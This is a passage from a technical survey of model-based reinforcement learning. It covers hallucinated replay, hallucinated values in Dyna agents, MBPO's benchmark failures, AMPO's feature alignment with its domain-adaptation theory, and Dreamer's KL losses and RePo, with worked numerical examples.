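Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this kind of training should help. Imagine carrying out the same actions in the environment and in the model. At some step the environment is in state s and the model in state z. If the agent takes action a, the environment moves to σ(s, a). The hallucinated error is the probability that the model, starting from z, fails to predict σ(s, a). For rollouts of T steps, the average error in the values that the model assigns is at most

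2M · Σ γᵗ · E[1 − P̂(σ(s, a) | z, a)],

where M is the largest possible reward, P̂ is the model's probability, E is an average over the states and actions reached at step t, and the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1.

The usual bound measures the model's errors from real states and assumes that a rollout never recovers from a mistake. It therefore gives early errors much more weight than the bound above does. With γ = 0.9 and T = 15, an error at the first step has a weight of 6.9 in the usual bound and 0.9 in the new one. Talvitie proved that the new bound is never looser if the environment is deterministic and the actions in the rollouts don't depend on the state, for example when they are random.

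Determinism matters for hallucinated replay. In a coin toss, even a perfect model may imagine tails when the real coin has landed heads. Hallucinated replay would then teach the model that a coin showing tails turns into one showing heads.

Talvitie built an algorithm on this result and guaranteed that its policies are, on average, nearly as good as any chosen comparison policy. The guarantee requires low hallucinated error, enough rollouts for planning, and training that starts from the kinds of states the comparison policy visits. It also requires a separate model for each step of the rollout. If one model handles all the steps, each correction changes the inputs it later trains on, and errors can produce further errors.

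The test was a shooting game in which the agent earned extra reward for hitting small bullseyes that moved back and forth. The model received only one image at a time, which didn't show the direction they were moving. Two earlier algorithms that trained their models on real states failed, while the self-correcting one learned a good policy. When the bullseyes stood still and a perfect model was possible, one of the earlier algorithms did better. With a single model for all steps, performance first rose and then collapsed as training rollouts grew longer. Shorter training rollouts reduced the problem, though without any guarantee.

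Hallucinated replay trains the model to respond to an imagined state as it would to the real state at the same moment, whereas AMPO trains the features of real and simulated transitions to match. Hallucinated replay doesn't specify what reward to assign to an imagined state that could never occur. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, pointed out that such states have no obvious reward, and extended the algorithm to train the reward function on them too.

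### The value of an impossible state

In *Hallucinating Value*, Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020) studied how the values a Dyna agent gives to imagined states affect its decisions. They call a predicted state "hallucinated" if it can't occur in the environment. The agent never visits such a state, so real experience never corrects its value directly. The value depends on how the designer initialised the value function and on how the function generalises from other states. Their hallucinated value hypothesis is that an agent learns worse policies if its planning updates move the values of real states towards those of simulated ones.

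One experiment used Borderworld, a grid with a goal in the centre and a border of squares that the agent can't enter. The agent's model was perfect except that it allowed steps into the border, and all values started high.

Suppose the agent stands beside the western border, six steps from the goal, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The goal gives a reward of 1, so the correct value of going east is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Suppose also that a real step west leaves the agent where it is, which makes the correct value of going west 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53. The model, however, predicts that the agent will enter a border square whose value is still 1. The planning update is

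Q(west) ← 0.53 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.53) = 0.72.

Q(west) now exceeds Q(east), so the agent walks into the wall. The update from that real step lowers Q(west) only to 0.68, because the update's target uses the inflated value of the same square. The next planning update raises Q(west) to 0.79.

Jafferjee and colleagues compared several ways of planning. A successor model predicts the next state, as in ordinary Dyna, while a predecessor model predicts the previous state. An update can also span one step or several.

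| Planning method | What the update does | Result in Borderworld |
|---|---|---|
| Successor model, one step | Moves a state's value towards that of the predicted next state | Failed |
| Successor model, several steps | Moves a real state's value towards that of a predicted later state | Failed |
| Predecessor model, one step, repeated | Moves a predicted earlier state's value towards that of the state after it, which may also be predicted | Failed |
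| Predecessor model, one step, not repeated | Moves a predicted earlier state's value towards that of a real state | Succeeded |
| Predecessor model, several steps | Moves a predicted earlier state's value towards that of a real state several steps later | Succeeded |

The repeated one-step predecessor is the most informative case because it fails despite using the same backward model as the version without repetition. Working backwards is therefore not enough to protect the agent. The model can step back into the border and then back out to a real square, and the agent then updates that square's value towards the border's value.

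The study also used three standard tasks (balancing a pole, crossing a puddle-filled grid and catching falling objects), with models learned from data. In the 2020 experiments, the three methods that had failed in Borderworld did worse than Q-learning on all three tasks, and the other two methods did better. Results were more mixed in a later, expanded version of the study. With a model trained in advance, two of those three methods beat Q-learning at pole balancing, and the predecessor method without repetition did worse than Q-learning in the puddle grid. The multi-step predecessor method still had the best overall record.

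Retraining the model during learning did not remove the problem. If a hallucinated state has too low a value, the agent stays away from the place where the model is wrong, and the model never gets the data that would correct it. An inflated value draws the agent towards that place, and the resulting data can correct the model.

### Success on one benchmark, failure on another

These experiments used small tasks. *When to Trust Your Model* introduced the best-known modern Dyna-style method, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO). MBPO trains several networks to predict the next state and reward, and uses them to generate short rollouts from stored real states. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) then trains the policy and value function on a mixture of real and imagined transitions.

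*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) compared MBPO with plain SAC on two sets of simulated robot tasks, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. Both sets use the same physics engine and include similar walking and hopping robots. The version of MBPO tested used one-step rollouts, and 95% of each training batch was imagined. MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six Gym tasks. On six of the fifteen DeepMind tasks, it never improved on a random initial policy, although SAC learned them. ALM, a Dyna-style method that imagines in a learned latent space and trains only its policy on the rollouts, showed the same pattern.

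They then looked for the cause. On a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, adding even a little imagined data severely damaged performance. None of the 174 combinations of settings they tried helped consistently. When they replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, MBPO began to learn tasks it had completely failed before, but on four of six tasks it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. Model error was therefore only part of the problem. The failure also does not extend to every Dyna-style agent, since DreamerV3 performs very well on the DeepMind tasks.

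Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced much of the failure to two details of MBPO's model. The model learned states and rewards with one loss, and the states were on a much larger scale. As an invented example, a 10% error in a state change of 10 adds 1 to a squared-error loss, while a 10% error in a reward of 0.1 adds only 0.0001. Training therefore did little to correct reward errors, and the model predicted rewards near zero. Because imagined transitions made up most of each batch, the value function learned low values for almost every action. The model also predicted the change in state rather than the next state, which made its predictions on these tasks far more uncertain.

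The follow-up paper reports seven tasks where MBPO had failed, one more than the first paper. MBPO beat SAC on five of them once the researchers rescaled states and rewards separately and had the model predict the next state directly. Neither change was enough alone. The two remaining failures were on hopping-robot tasks. On one of these, MBPO with both changes matched SAC once the researchers removed a contact sensor whose readings jump abruptly. Two MBPO variants that filter out or penalise uncertain predictions also failed on the humanoid task until the researchers made the same two changes to them.

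Imagined data can also stabilize value learning. *MAD-TD* (2024) reports that value functions are much less accurate for untried actions that the agent's current policy would take. Adding a small amount of model-generated data about these actions to the real data was enough to make learning stable. MAD-TD and MBPO differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the proportion of imagined data clearly isn't the only thing that matters.

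These comparisons show that a method can depend on details of its benchmark, but they don't test how a trained agent copes with deployment shift, because the agents trained from scratch on every task. After such a shift, an MBPO agent that kept learning would probably adapt slowly at first, because 95% of each batch would come from an outdated model.

### Which updates are safe

A Dyna-style agent uses the same value function for real and imagined experience, so imagined practice can improve its real decisions, but errors in imagined states can also affect them. The risk of this depends on which state the agent updates and where the target value for the update comes from.

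Updating a real state from a real transition involves no model error. Updating an imagined state towards the value of a real one is the safest use of a model. In Borderworld, such an update would lower the border square's value from 1 to 0.77, and the agent would never visit that square. Updating a real state towards the value of an imagined one is riskier because an error can directly change a value the agent uses to make decisions, although MBPO's success in Gym shows that such updates can work when the model is good. Updates between two imagined states don't affect real states directly, but a later update can carry an error from an imagined state to a real one.

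Even the safest direction can produce wrong values. If the model wrongly predicts that a push from some real position leads to the goal, that position will get too high a value. An error in a predicted reward, such as those MBPO uses, has a similar effect. In a neural network, changing the value of an imagined state also changes the values of similar real ones. Backward models have a further difficulty because several earlier states may lead to the same later one.

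A forward model can use the safer direction too. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agents MuZero and Muesli run their models along actions the agent really took, and train the predicted values towards targets based on real experience. The paper adds updates that make the model and the value function agree with each other. In small random environments, one version of these updates estimated values faster than Dyna, while another made the estimates worse. Farquhar and colleagues kept training on real data throughout, because a model that predicts no reward would agree perfectly with a value function that is zero everywhere.

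## AMPO: matching the features of real and simulated transitions

MBPO trains its world model on real transitions, then applies it to states the model has predicted. *Model-based Policy Optimization with Unsupervised Model Adaptation* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced AMPO, an agent that aims to reduce the resulting errors by giving real and imagined inputs similar internal features in the model. Because AMPO is MBPO with this feature alignment added, it is the most direct early test of alignment in a model-based agent.

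Each network in AMPO's world model has an encoder, which turns a state and an action into a feature vector, and a decoder, which turns that vector into a prediction of the next state. AMPO aligns the encoder's features. The policy never receives these features, because it acts on the plain state (for a walking robot, mostly joint angles and speeds) in both real and imagined experience. Alignment can therefore help the policy only by improving the imagined data it trains on.

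### A lower bound on the real return

Shen and colleagues started from a bound on how much worse a policy can do in reality than in the model. Let η be the policy's return in the real environment and η̂ its return in the model, both scaled to a weighted average reward per step. Then

η ≥ η̂ − R·ε − γR·V·d(ρ_real, ρ_model) − γR·E[√(2·KL(T‖T̂))],

where R is the largest possible reward, V is the volume of the state space, and T and T̂ are the real and predicted transition probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

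| Term | What it measures | What AMPO does about it |
|---|---|---|
| η̂ | The policy's return in the model | Trains the policy to raise it |
| R·ε | How far the real states that the current policy visits differ from those that past policies visited | Leaves it alone, since reducing it would discourage exploration |
| γR·V·d | How far the real state–action pairs in the training data differ from the pairs that the current policy produces in the model | Aligns the features |
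| γR·E[√(2·KL)] | The model's prediction error on real data | Trains the model on real data |

The bound is more useful as a guide to what to reduce than as a numerical guarantee. The third term comes from adding up the mismatch over all possible next states and counting each one as if it were the worst. Shen and colleagues also derive a version without V or ε, but it needs stronger assumptions.

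Changing an encoder can reduce the distance d between two sets of states and actions even though the sets themselves don't change. The distance compares the averages of certain functions over the two sets. The relevant functions here are the model's own predictions, which depend on a state and action only through the encoder. If one encoder gives both sets the same feature distribution, the average predictions therefore agree as well. An encoder that mapped every input to the same vector would make the feature distributions identical, but the prediction error in the last term would be very large, so AMPO has to balance the distance against the prediction error. This argument fits AMPO only loosely, because AMPO uses two encoders during alignment.

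### How AMPO measures and reduces the difference

AMPO compares the feature distributions using the Wasserstein-1 distance. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, liken this kind of distance to the work of reshaping one pile of sand into another, which depends on how much sand moves and how far. Suppose each feature vector held a single number, and three real pushes gave 1, 2 and 3 while three imagined pushes gave 2, 3 and 7. Matching the numbers in order minimizes the total movement needed to turn the first set into the second, and moves them by 1, 1 and 4. The average, 2, is the Wasserstein-1 distance.

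AMPO's feature vectors hold 200 numbers, so it estimates the distance with a critic, a network that gives each vector a score. Training increases the difference between the average score of the real vectors and that of the imagined ones. A penalty discourages the score from changing by more than 1 per unit of distance between vectors. If the score stays within that limit, the largest possible difference equals the Wasserstein-1 distance. In the example, scoring each number x as −x gives averages of −2 and −4, which differ by 2.

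A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart could also guide the encoder, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it gives almost no guidance when the sets barely overlap. Even then, the Wasserstein distance falls as the sets move closer together. *World Translation* (2026) describes a robot experiment in which the classifiers' task was too easy. A network was trained to translate the next observation from one domain into the other, and training collapsed immediately. The current observation and action alone revealed the domain with 79–85% accuracy, so the classifiers could ignore the translated observation. The method therefore translates a latent variable that is meant to isolate information about the dynamics.

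AMPO repeats the following steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores the transitions.
2. After every 250 real steps (125 in the simplest task), it trains its world model, an ensemble of seven networks, on the stored transitions.
3. Starting from stored real states, the model and the current policy generate rollouts of between 1 and 20 steps.
4. The agent copies the encoder, so that one copy processes real pairs and the other imagined pairs. The critic takes five training steps to estimate the distance, and then the encoders take one step to reduce it. The number of encoder steps per round ranges from 6 to 3,000, depending on the task.
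5. As in MBPO, SAC updates the policy on both real and imagined transitions.

Step 4 updates the two encoders' weights separately, so the weights can differ even when the features match. The next round of model training starts from the encoder for imagined data. The policy therefore benefits from the alignment only after the model has trained on real data again. The decoder learns only from real data, to keep its predictions unbiased.

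Shen and colleagues also tried a version with one shared encoder and another that kept the real encoder fixed. Both did about as well as the untied version, which was slightly ahead. Few experiments vary weight sharing while keeping the rest of the agent the same, and in this one sharing made little difference once the features were aligned.

### Results on six robot tasks

Shen and colleagues tested AMPO on six OpenAI Gym tasks simulated with the MuJoCo physics engine: InvertedPendulum, Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and HalfCheetah. They trained the agents with five random seeds. On every task, AMPO learned faster than SAC and the model-based agents MBPO, PETS and SLBO. Its final performance was comparable to SAC's.

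AMPO's world model also had lower one-step errors than MBPO's, both on its training data and on real transitions held out from training. For longer predictions, the researchers measured the compounding error over h steps,

(1/h)·Σ‖ŝᵢ − sᵢ‖²,

where sᵢ is the real state after i actions and ŝᵢ is the state in a rollout with the same actions. This was lower for AMPO in Hopper, the one task for which they reported it. Each agent collected its own data, however, so part of the difference might reflect what the two policies did and not how well the models had learned.

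Stronger evidence comes from tests in which the agents relied more heavily on their models. In Hopper, MBPO normally lengthens its rollouts from 1 to 15 steps between epochs 20 and 100, where an epoch is 1,000 real steps. AMPO lengthens them from 1 to 20 steps between epochs 5 and 45. Using longer rollouts earlier in training improved AMPO but slightly harmed MBPO. Training the policy more often per real step also slightly harmed MBPO but had little effect on AMPO.

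Alignment helped only early in training. As real data accumulated, the difference in model error between AMPO and MBPO shrank, and Shen and colleagues stopped the alignment after a set amount of data (40,000 real steps in Hopper). Continuing it brought no further gain. Ordinary MBPO training also slowly reduced the distance between real and imagined features, even without an alignment term in its loss.

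More alignment did not always improve performance. In Hopper, performance rose with the number of encoder steps up to a point and then fell. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the need for features that are similar across real and simulated data but still keep the differences the model needs for prediction.

All six tasks come from Gym, where MBPO already works well. Feature alignment would probably not have made MBPO work on the DeepMind tasks, because much of the trouble there had other causes.

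### The theory behind alignment

AMPO borrows its method from domain adaptation, which studies how a predictor can learn from labelled examples in one domain, the source, and work in another, the target, where labels are scarce or absent. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a widely used bound for yes-or-no predictions. Leaving out a correction for limited samples, it is

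target error ≤ source error + ½·D + λ.

Two predictors of the chosen type may disagree more often in one domain than in the other. D is twice the largest such difference for any pair of predictors. λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that a single predictor of that type can achieve. If the source error is 5%, ½·D is 10% and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

Ben-David and colleagues estimate divergences of this kind by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. With equal numbers of examples from each domain and a classifier error rate of e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. So one term in the bound measures how easily the domains can be told apart.

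In AMPO, real data are the source, because the agent has observed the correct next states, and imagined data are the target. Model training reduces the source error and alignment aims to reduce the divergence, but neither controls λ. Alignment can raise λ, and the agent cannot detect this because it has no correct next states for the imagined inputs.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes et al., 2019) gives an example in which this goes as wrong as possible. (Lead author Han Zhao later co-wrote the AMPO paper.) In the source domain, inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is "yes" above −0.5. In the target domain, inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is "yes" below 1.5. The rule "yes between −0.5 and 1.5" is always right in both domains.

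Now suppose that an encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, so their distributions match perfectly. But a feature of 0.7 means "yes" in the source and "no" in the target, and the labels conflict in the same way at every other value. Whatever rule the predictor uses, its error rates in the two domains add up to 1, so λ has risen from 0 to 1. No measure of distance between the feature distributions would reveal this problem, but testing a decoder across the two domains, as Chen and colleagues did, could reveal it.

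### When matching features forces errors

Perfect alignment also causes errors whenever the correct answers occur at different rates in the two domains. Suppose the block-pushing robot's model must predict whether a push will move the block. The real data include many clumsy pushes from early in training, so the correct answer is "yes" for 50% of real inputs. The current policy is better at reaching the block, so the figure for imagined inputs is 90%.

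If the two sets of features have identical distributions, the model must answer "yes" equally often for both. Call this rate p. The model is then wrong on at least |p − 0.5| of the real inputs and at least |0.9 − p| of the imagined ones:

| Rate of "yes" answers (p) | Minimum error on real inputs | Minimum error on imagined inputs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
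| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Any p below 0.5 or above 0.9 gives a larger sum, so the two error rates always add up to at least 0.4. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the general result in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, which studies predictions about different groups of people. If a predictor gives positive answers at the same rate in two groups, its error rates in those groups add up to at least the difference between their true rates of positive cases.

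The earlier bound from Zhao and colleagues is looser, giving only about 0.07 for this example, but it covers imperfect matches and also holds when each domain has its own encoder. AMPO's untied encoders therefore don't avoid the limit. The table's argument applies to them too, because it depends only on the features having the same distribution.

Partial alignment lowers the minimum total error. If the probability of every set of feature vectors differs by at most 0.3 between the two domains, the rates of "yes" answers can differ by up to 0.3, and the errors need only add up to 0.1.

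Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this limit in practice when they trained networks to transfer between collections of digit images. In four transfers, accuracy on the target collection rose quickly in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell even though accuracy on the source collection kept improving. AMPO's decline after too many alignment steps looks similar, but nobody has shown that differences in the correct answers caused it.

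*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls the combination of invariant features and low source error "fundamentally flawed" when the correct answers are distributed differently in the two domains. That seems too harsh for AMPO. Its rollouts are short and start from real states, which limits how far simulated transitions can differ from real ones, and it retrains the model on real data after every round of alignment. But an improving policy is supposed to produce different transitions from earlier policies, so the conditions for the problem are always present to some degree.

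### Other ways to correct the mismatch

The AMPO team later tested whether feature alignment was necessary. In *Adaptation Augmented Model-based Policy Optimization* (2023), Shen, Lai and colleagues compared FAMPO, an updated version of AMPO, with IAMPO, an agent that does not align features. When training its model, IAMPO gives more weight to real transitions that resemble imagined ones. For example, if a certain kind of push makes up 10% of the real data and 30% of the imagined data, each real example of it counts three times.

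On the same six tasks, now with eight random seeds, FAMPO and IAMPO performed about equally well, and both outperformed MBPO. Both agents also trained their policies more often on imagined transitions where the ensemble's predictions agreed. When the researchers removed this preference and repeated the comparison on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, alignment and re-weighting each still improved on MBPO. AMPO's gains therefore seem to come from correcting the mismatch between the model's training data and its later inputs, and a common feature distribution is just one way to do that.

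*Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion. It found that MBPO's model could be accurate on average over the data from all past policies but still have a high error for the current one, and that training the model to convergence did little to reduce this error. Its method, PDML, weights the data from each past policy in inverse proportion to how much that policy's choice of actions differs from the current policy's. For example, two past policies at distances of 0.1 and 0.4 would get relative weights of 80% and 20%. PDML made existing model-based agents learn faster on MuJoCo tasks, again without aligning features.

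Alignment can also compare individual pairs of real and imagined states. In *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Kang and colleagues start from a real state, carry out the same actions in the model and the environment, and train the imagined state to give the same action values as the corresponding real state. If the model confused the left and right edges of the table, this comparison would penalise it wherever the confusion changed the values, whereas a comparison of overall distributions might miss the error. The full method also matches the features of each pair, so its good results on Atari and DeepMind tasks are not due to the values alone.

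Zhu and colleagues describe some newer latent world models that also use the Wasserstein distance. These models compare the encoded real next states with the predicted latent next states for a given state and action, whereas AMPO compares all real inputs with all imagined ones at once. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the distance treats errors of equal size as equally serious unless the designer specifies otherwise. However, a robot with a two-fingered gripper might still grasp a block after a small position error in one direction but miss it after an equal error in the perpendicular direction.

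*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes training the model on harder inputs instead of matching features from different sources. It makes small changes to the latent states and actions in the training data, choosing the changes that most increase the model's prediction error. The model must then learn to predict correctly from unfamiliar inputs, much as in hallucinated replay.

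### No test in a changed environment

Every AMPO experiment, including those from 2023, tested the agent in the environment that its model had learned from, so the results are about the model gap and don't show whether an aligned agent would cope better with a heavier robot or a more slippery floor.

The aligned encoder may not help the agent adapt to a change in physics. Once training ends, the policy acts without the world model, so the encoder can't help it respond. If the agent keeps learning, the change affects mainly the last term of the bound, the model's prediction error on real data. For example, if somebody fills the block with lead, the same push moves it less far, but the encoder receives the same state and action as before, so matching features can't correct the prediction. The model needs new real transitions, and it would learn from them sooner if the agent weighted them more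 heavily than old ones.

AMPO might still produce a more robust policy indirectly, through better imagined data. Researchers could test this by training MBPO, AMPO and IAMPO to the same return on Hopper, freezing the policies, and comparing how much return each loses as the robot's mass or the floor's friction changes.

According to Zhu and colleagues, the 2025 method CompFlow uses Wasserstein distance to estimate how much transitions differ between an original environment and one with changed physics, and then sends the agent to explore where the old data are least informative. AMPO instead trains its encoders to remove the differences between the features of real and simulated transitions.

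## Dreamer: one latent state, inferred or predicted

In Dreamer, a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, the policy takes the world model's latent state as input. AMPO's policy, by contrast, never receives the features that its world model aligns. Dreamer infers the latent state during real experience and predicts it in imagination. Part of the training objective pulls the inferred and predicted states together, which makes the state easier to predict but can also remove information that the agent needs.

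### Memory, inference and prediction

Dreamer's latent state comes from a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced this design for an agent that planned its actions instead of learning a policy. An RSSM divides the state into a memory h, which involves no randomness of its own, and a code z, which the model draws from a probability distribution. With x as the observation and a as the action, each step has these parts:

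- memory: h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1))
- inferred code: z(t) drawn from q(z | h(t), x(t))
- predicted code: z(t) drawn from p(z | h(t)).

In the 2018 experiments, good planning needed both a memory and random codes. A model with only a memory can represent just one future for each sequence of actions, and a planner can easily exploit its errors. If the model has only random codes, it tends to lose information, because everything it stores must pass through a new random draw at each step. Information from the image reaches the memory only through the code, so any limit on the code also limits what the rest of the agent can use.

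*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) described DreamerV3, whose code is a set of categorical variables, each of which has one of several possible values. A decoder rebuilds the image from the memory and the code, and other networks predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. The policy (called the actor in the Dreamer papers) and the value function (the critic) also take the memory and the code as inputs.

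The actor uses the same weights in real and imagined experience and gets no label showing whether a code is inferred or predicted. It learns entirely from 16-step imagined rollouts that start from states inferred from stored real experience. With γ = 0.997, the effective horizon is about 333 steps, so the critic has to estimate most of the return. The critic also trains mainly on rollouts, but it trains on real sequences with a weight of 0.3, which makes it partly a Dyna-style learner.

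Starting from real experience reduces how much the model has to generate. In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018), Buesing, Weber and colleagues extended this idea with a method that infers the hidden circumstances behind a whole real episode, then imagines different actions in the same circumstances. They expected this to beat ordinary imagination when a model predicts the effects of actions well but is bad at generating realistic situations. The method improved both policy evaluation and policy training in a box-pushing puzzle where each tile had a 90% chance of appearing empty at any step.

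### Two losses from one divergence

DreamerV3 measures the difference between the inferred and predicted distributions with the KL divergence, and uses it in two losses:

- dynamics loss = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p]), with weight 1
- representation loss = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)]), with weight 0.1.

Here sg stands for "stop-gradient": training treats the distribution in brackets as fixed. The two losses always have the same value, but they adjust different networks. The dynamics loss improves the world model's predictions by moving them towards the inferred codes. Its gradients also reach earlier codes through the memory, which encourages the encoder to keep information that later predictions need. The representation loss makes the inferred codes easier to predict by moving them towards the predictions.

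Another loss, with weight 1, trains the model to rebuild the image and predict the reward and the end of the episode. Like CRAR's other training signals, it keeps the encoder from giving every image the same code. The "max(1, …)", known as free bits, is another safeguard. When the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), both KL losses have no effect, and training concentrates on the other predictions.

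The small weight on the representation loss is a compromise. Earlier agents needed strong pressure to simplify their codes in complex 3D scenes, which contain a lot of irrelevant detail. The same pressure did harm in some games with static backgrounds, where a single pixel can matter. Combining free bits with a weight of 0.1 let Hafner and colleagues use one configuration for more than 150 tasks.

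When DreamerV3's stabilising techniques were removed one at a time on 14 tasks, performance depended most on the KL objective. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) had already tested KL balancing, the unequal weighting of the objective's two directions. Removing it substantially lowered scores in many Atari games, though with only two training runs per version. These experiments are among the few that vary how the agent links inference to prediction, but they measured learning in the training environment, not robustness to changes at deployment.

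The KL losses are also stricter than AMPO's alignment of whole distributions, because they compare the inferred and predicted codes for the same moment.

### An example with two categories

Suppose the block-pushing robot's code has a single variable with two categories, "on the square" and "short of the square". After a push, the world model predicts a 10% chance that the block is on the square. The camera image then arrives, and the encoder puts the chance at 90%. The divergence is

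0.9·ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76 nats,

which is above 1, so both losses are active. The dynamics loss raises the predicted 10%, and the representation loss lowers the inferred 90%.

Training pushes the prediction about 20 times as hard as the inference. Networks usually adjust probabilities through their log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. At these values, the dynamics loss has a slope of 0.8 with respect to the prediction's log-odds. The representation loss has a slope of 0.4 with respect to the encoder's log-odds, which its weight of 0.1 reduces to 0.04. If only the prediction moved, both losses would have no further effect once it reached about 24%. In a real DreamerV3 agent, the allowance of 1 nat covers all the variables together, so the predictions have to be closer to the encoder's probabilities than this example suggests.

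Suppose that a lamp in the background switches on or off at random at every step. If a two-category variable records the lamp with 99% certainty, the best possible prediction is still 50%, and the divergence is 0.64 nats. Two such lamps bring the total to 1.27 nats, which is over the allowance. Since better prediction can't reduce this total, the encoder can reduce it by recording the lamps less precisely, but then the decoder rebuilds the image less well.

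The calculation would be the same if the variable recorded a person's hand reaching unpredictably across the table, because the KL losses don't distinguish a harmless flicker from a hand that the robot might hit. Whether the hand stays in the code depends on the other losses, which reflect how many pixels it changes and whether it has affected rewards in the training data.

### Conflicting pressures on the code

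In *MInCo*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described this conflict in terms of information. The average KL divergence is an upper limit on how much information the current image adds to the code beyond what the previous state and action provide. If it averages 1 nat, for example, the image adds at most 1.44 bits. Reducing the divergence therefore pushes information about the image out of the code, but the model needs that information to rebuild the image.

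The conflict is mild when the background is still, because most changes in the image then follow from the agent's actions and a good model can predict them. A moving background adds changes unrelated to those actions. In experiments on simulated robots, Sun and colleagues found that the conflict did little harm with simple static backgrounds but considerable harm with moving ones. Their agent has no image decoder. They train its encoder to give similar features to two slightly shifted copies of the same image, and put more weight on predicting the dynamics as training goes on. With moving backgrounds, it outperformed the other model-based agents they tested.

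Another approach is to filter the image before encoding it and reconstruct only the filtered image, as the agent in *TaskSense* (2026) does. This agent matched DreamerV3 on nearly all standard DeepMind Control tasks and did better when the images contained distractions. This suggests an agent can drop a lot of visual detail without losing performance, at least on tasks where the relevant part of the image is easy to identify.

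### RePo: keeping only what predicts reward

Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, used the pressure towards predictability as a defence against distractions. RePo keeps the RSSM but removes the image decoder. It trains the code to predict rewards while limiting how much the current image can add to it:

maximise Σ E[log P(r | z)], subject to Σ E[KL(q ‖ p)] ≤ ε.

Here P(r | z) is the probability the model gives to the observed reward r, and ε is the limit. Training adjusts the strength of the penalty, raising it when the divergence is above ε and lowering it otherwise. A television in the background makes the next image hard to predict but doesn't affect the reward, so leaving it out of the code reduces the divergence without making the reward harder to predict.

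An unpredictable event can stay in the code if it helps to predict reward. The code would probably include a hand that often knocks the robot's block away, because this reduces the robot's reward. If the hand had never touched the block during training, RePo would treat it much like the television. RePo therefore filters by relevance to the rewards the agent has experienced, which isn't always the same as relevance to safety.

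The experiments covered several kinds of background:

| Task | Background in training | Background in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six DeepMind Control tasks | Moving videos | Moving videos | RePo learned faster and reached higher returns than six other methods |
| Three simulated robot-arm tasks | Realistic interiors of many homes | Realistic interiors of many homes | RePo learned all three, while Dreamer fell short |
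| A wheeled robot finding a goal in a real room | Two televisions playing random videos | Two televisions playing random videos | RePo succeeded in 62.5% of attempts and Dreamer in none |
| Three DeepMind Control tasks | Static | Moving videos | RePo needed to adapt its encoder |

The robot result is impressive because it took only 15,000 steps in the real room, but the televisions were already there during training. Only the last row involves a deployment shift, and RePo's original encoder was not reliable there. The rest of the model had been trained to ignore unpredictable features, but the encoder had never processed images like those in deployment and could turn them into misleading features before they reached the latent state.

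Zhu and colleagues therefore retrained the image encoder in the changed environment and left the world model and policy alone. They required the new features to fall within the range of the old ones, but not to occur with the same frequency. They had first tried to match the two distributions, as in ordinary feature alignment. This worked less well because an agent with a faulty encoder acts badly and visits different situations from a trained agent, so the distributions shouldn't match. The team also recorded ten pairs of episodes with the same actions in both environments, and trained the encoder to give matching images the same features.

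With both measures, RePo recovered nearly all of its original performance within 50,000 steps. Without the paired episodes, the features tended to collapse towards a single point, but the paired episodes alone weren't enough. This result agrees with François-Lavet and Precup's experiment on negative images, and the method has the same drawback of needing matched images from before and after the change.

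Later results were less favourable. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, compared RePo with HRSSM, a modified Dreamer that also has no image decoder. HRSSM hides random blocks of each video and trains the features of the incomplete video to match those of the full one. It also trains states to be similar when they lead to similar rewards and similar later states. On two robot-arm tasks with realistic home backgrounds, the scores after 100,000 training steps were:

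| Agent | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|
| RePo | 83 ± 22 | 92 ± 88 |
| HRSSM | 284 ± 85 | 278 ± 97 |

DreamerV3 scored 138 ± 83 on Turn Faucet, higher than RePo, though the spreads overlap. RePo did very well on both tasks in its original paper, so its advantage over Dreamer there may depend on the training budget or the implementation. RePo still had a small lead over HRSSM on a pole-balancing task with a moving background, perhaps because HRSSM's random masking sometimes hid the thin pole.

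RePo is also weaker when the task changes, because its world model contains mainly what one reward function requires. If the robot later had to push the block to a different square, the code might not record where that square was. A Dreamer agent that rebuilds the whole image would be more likely to represent it already. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest training on several reward functions at once.

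### Obstacles that fade in imagination

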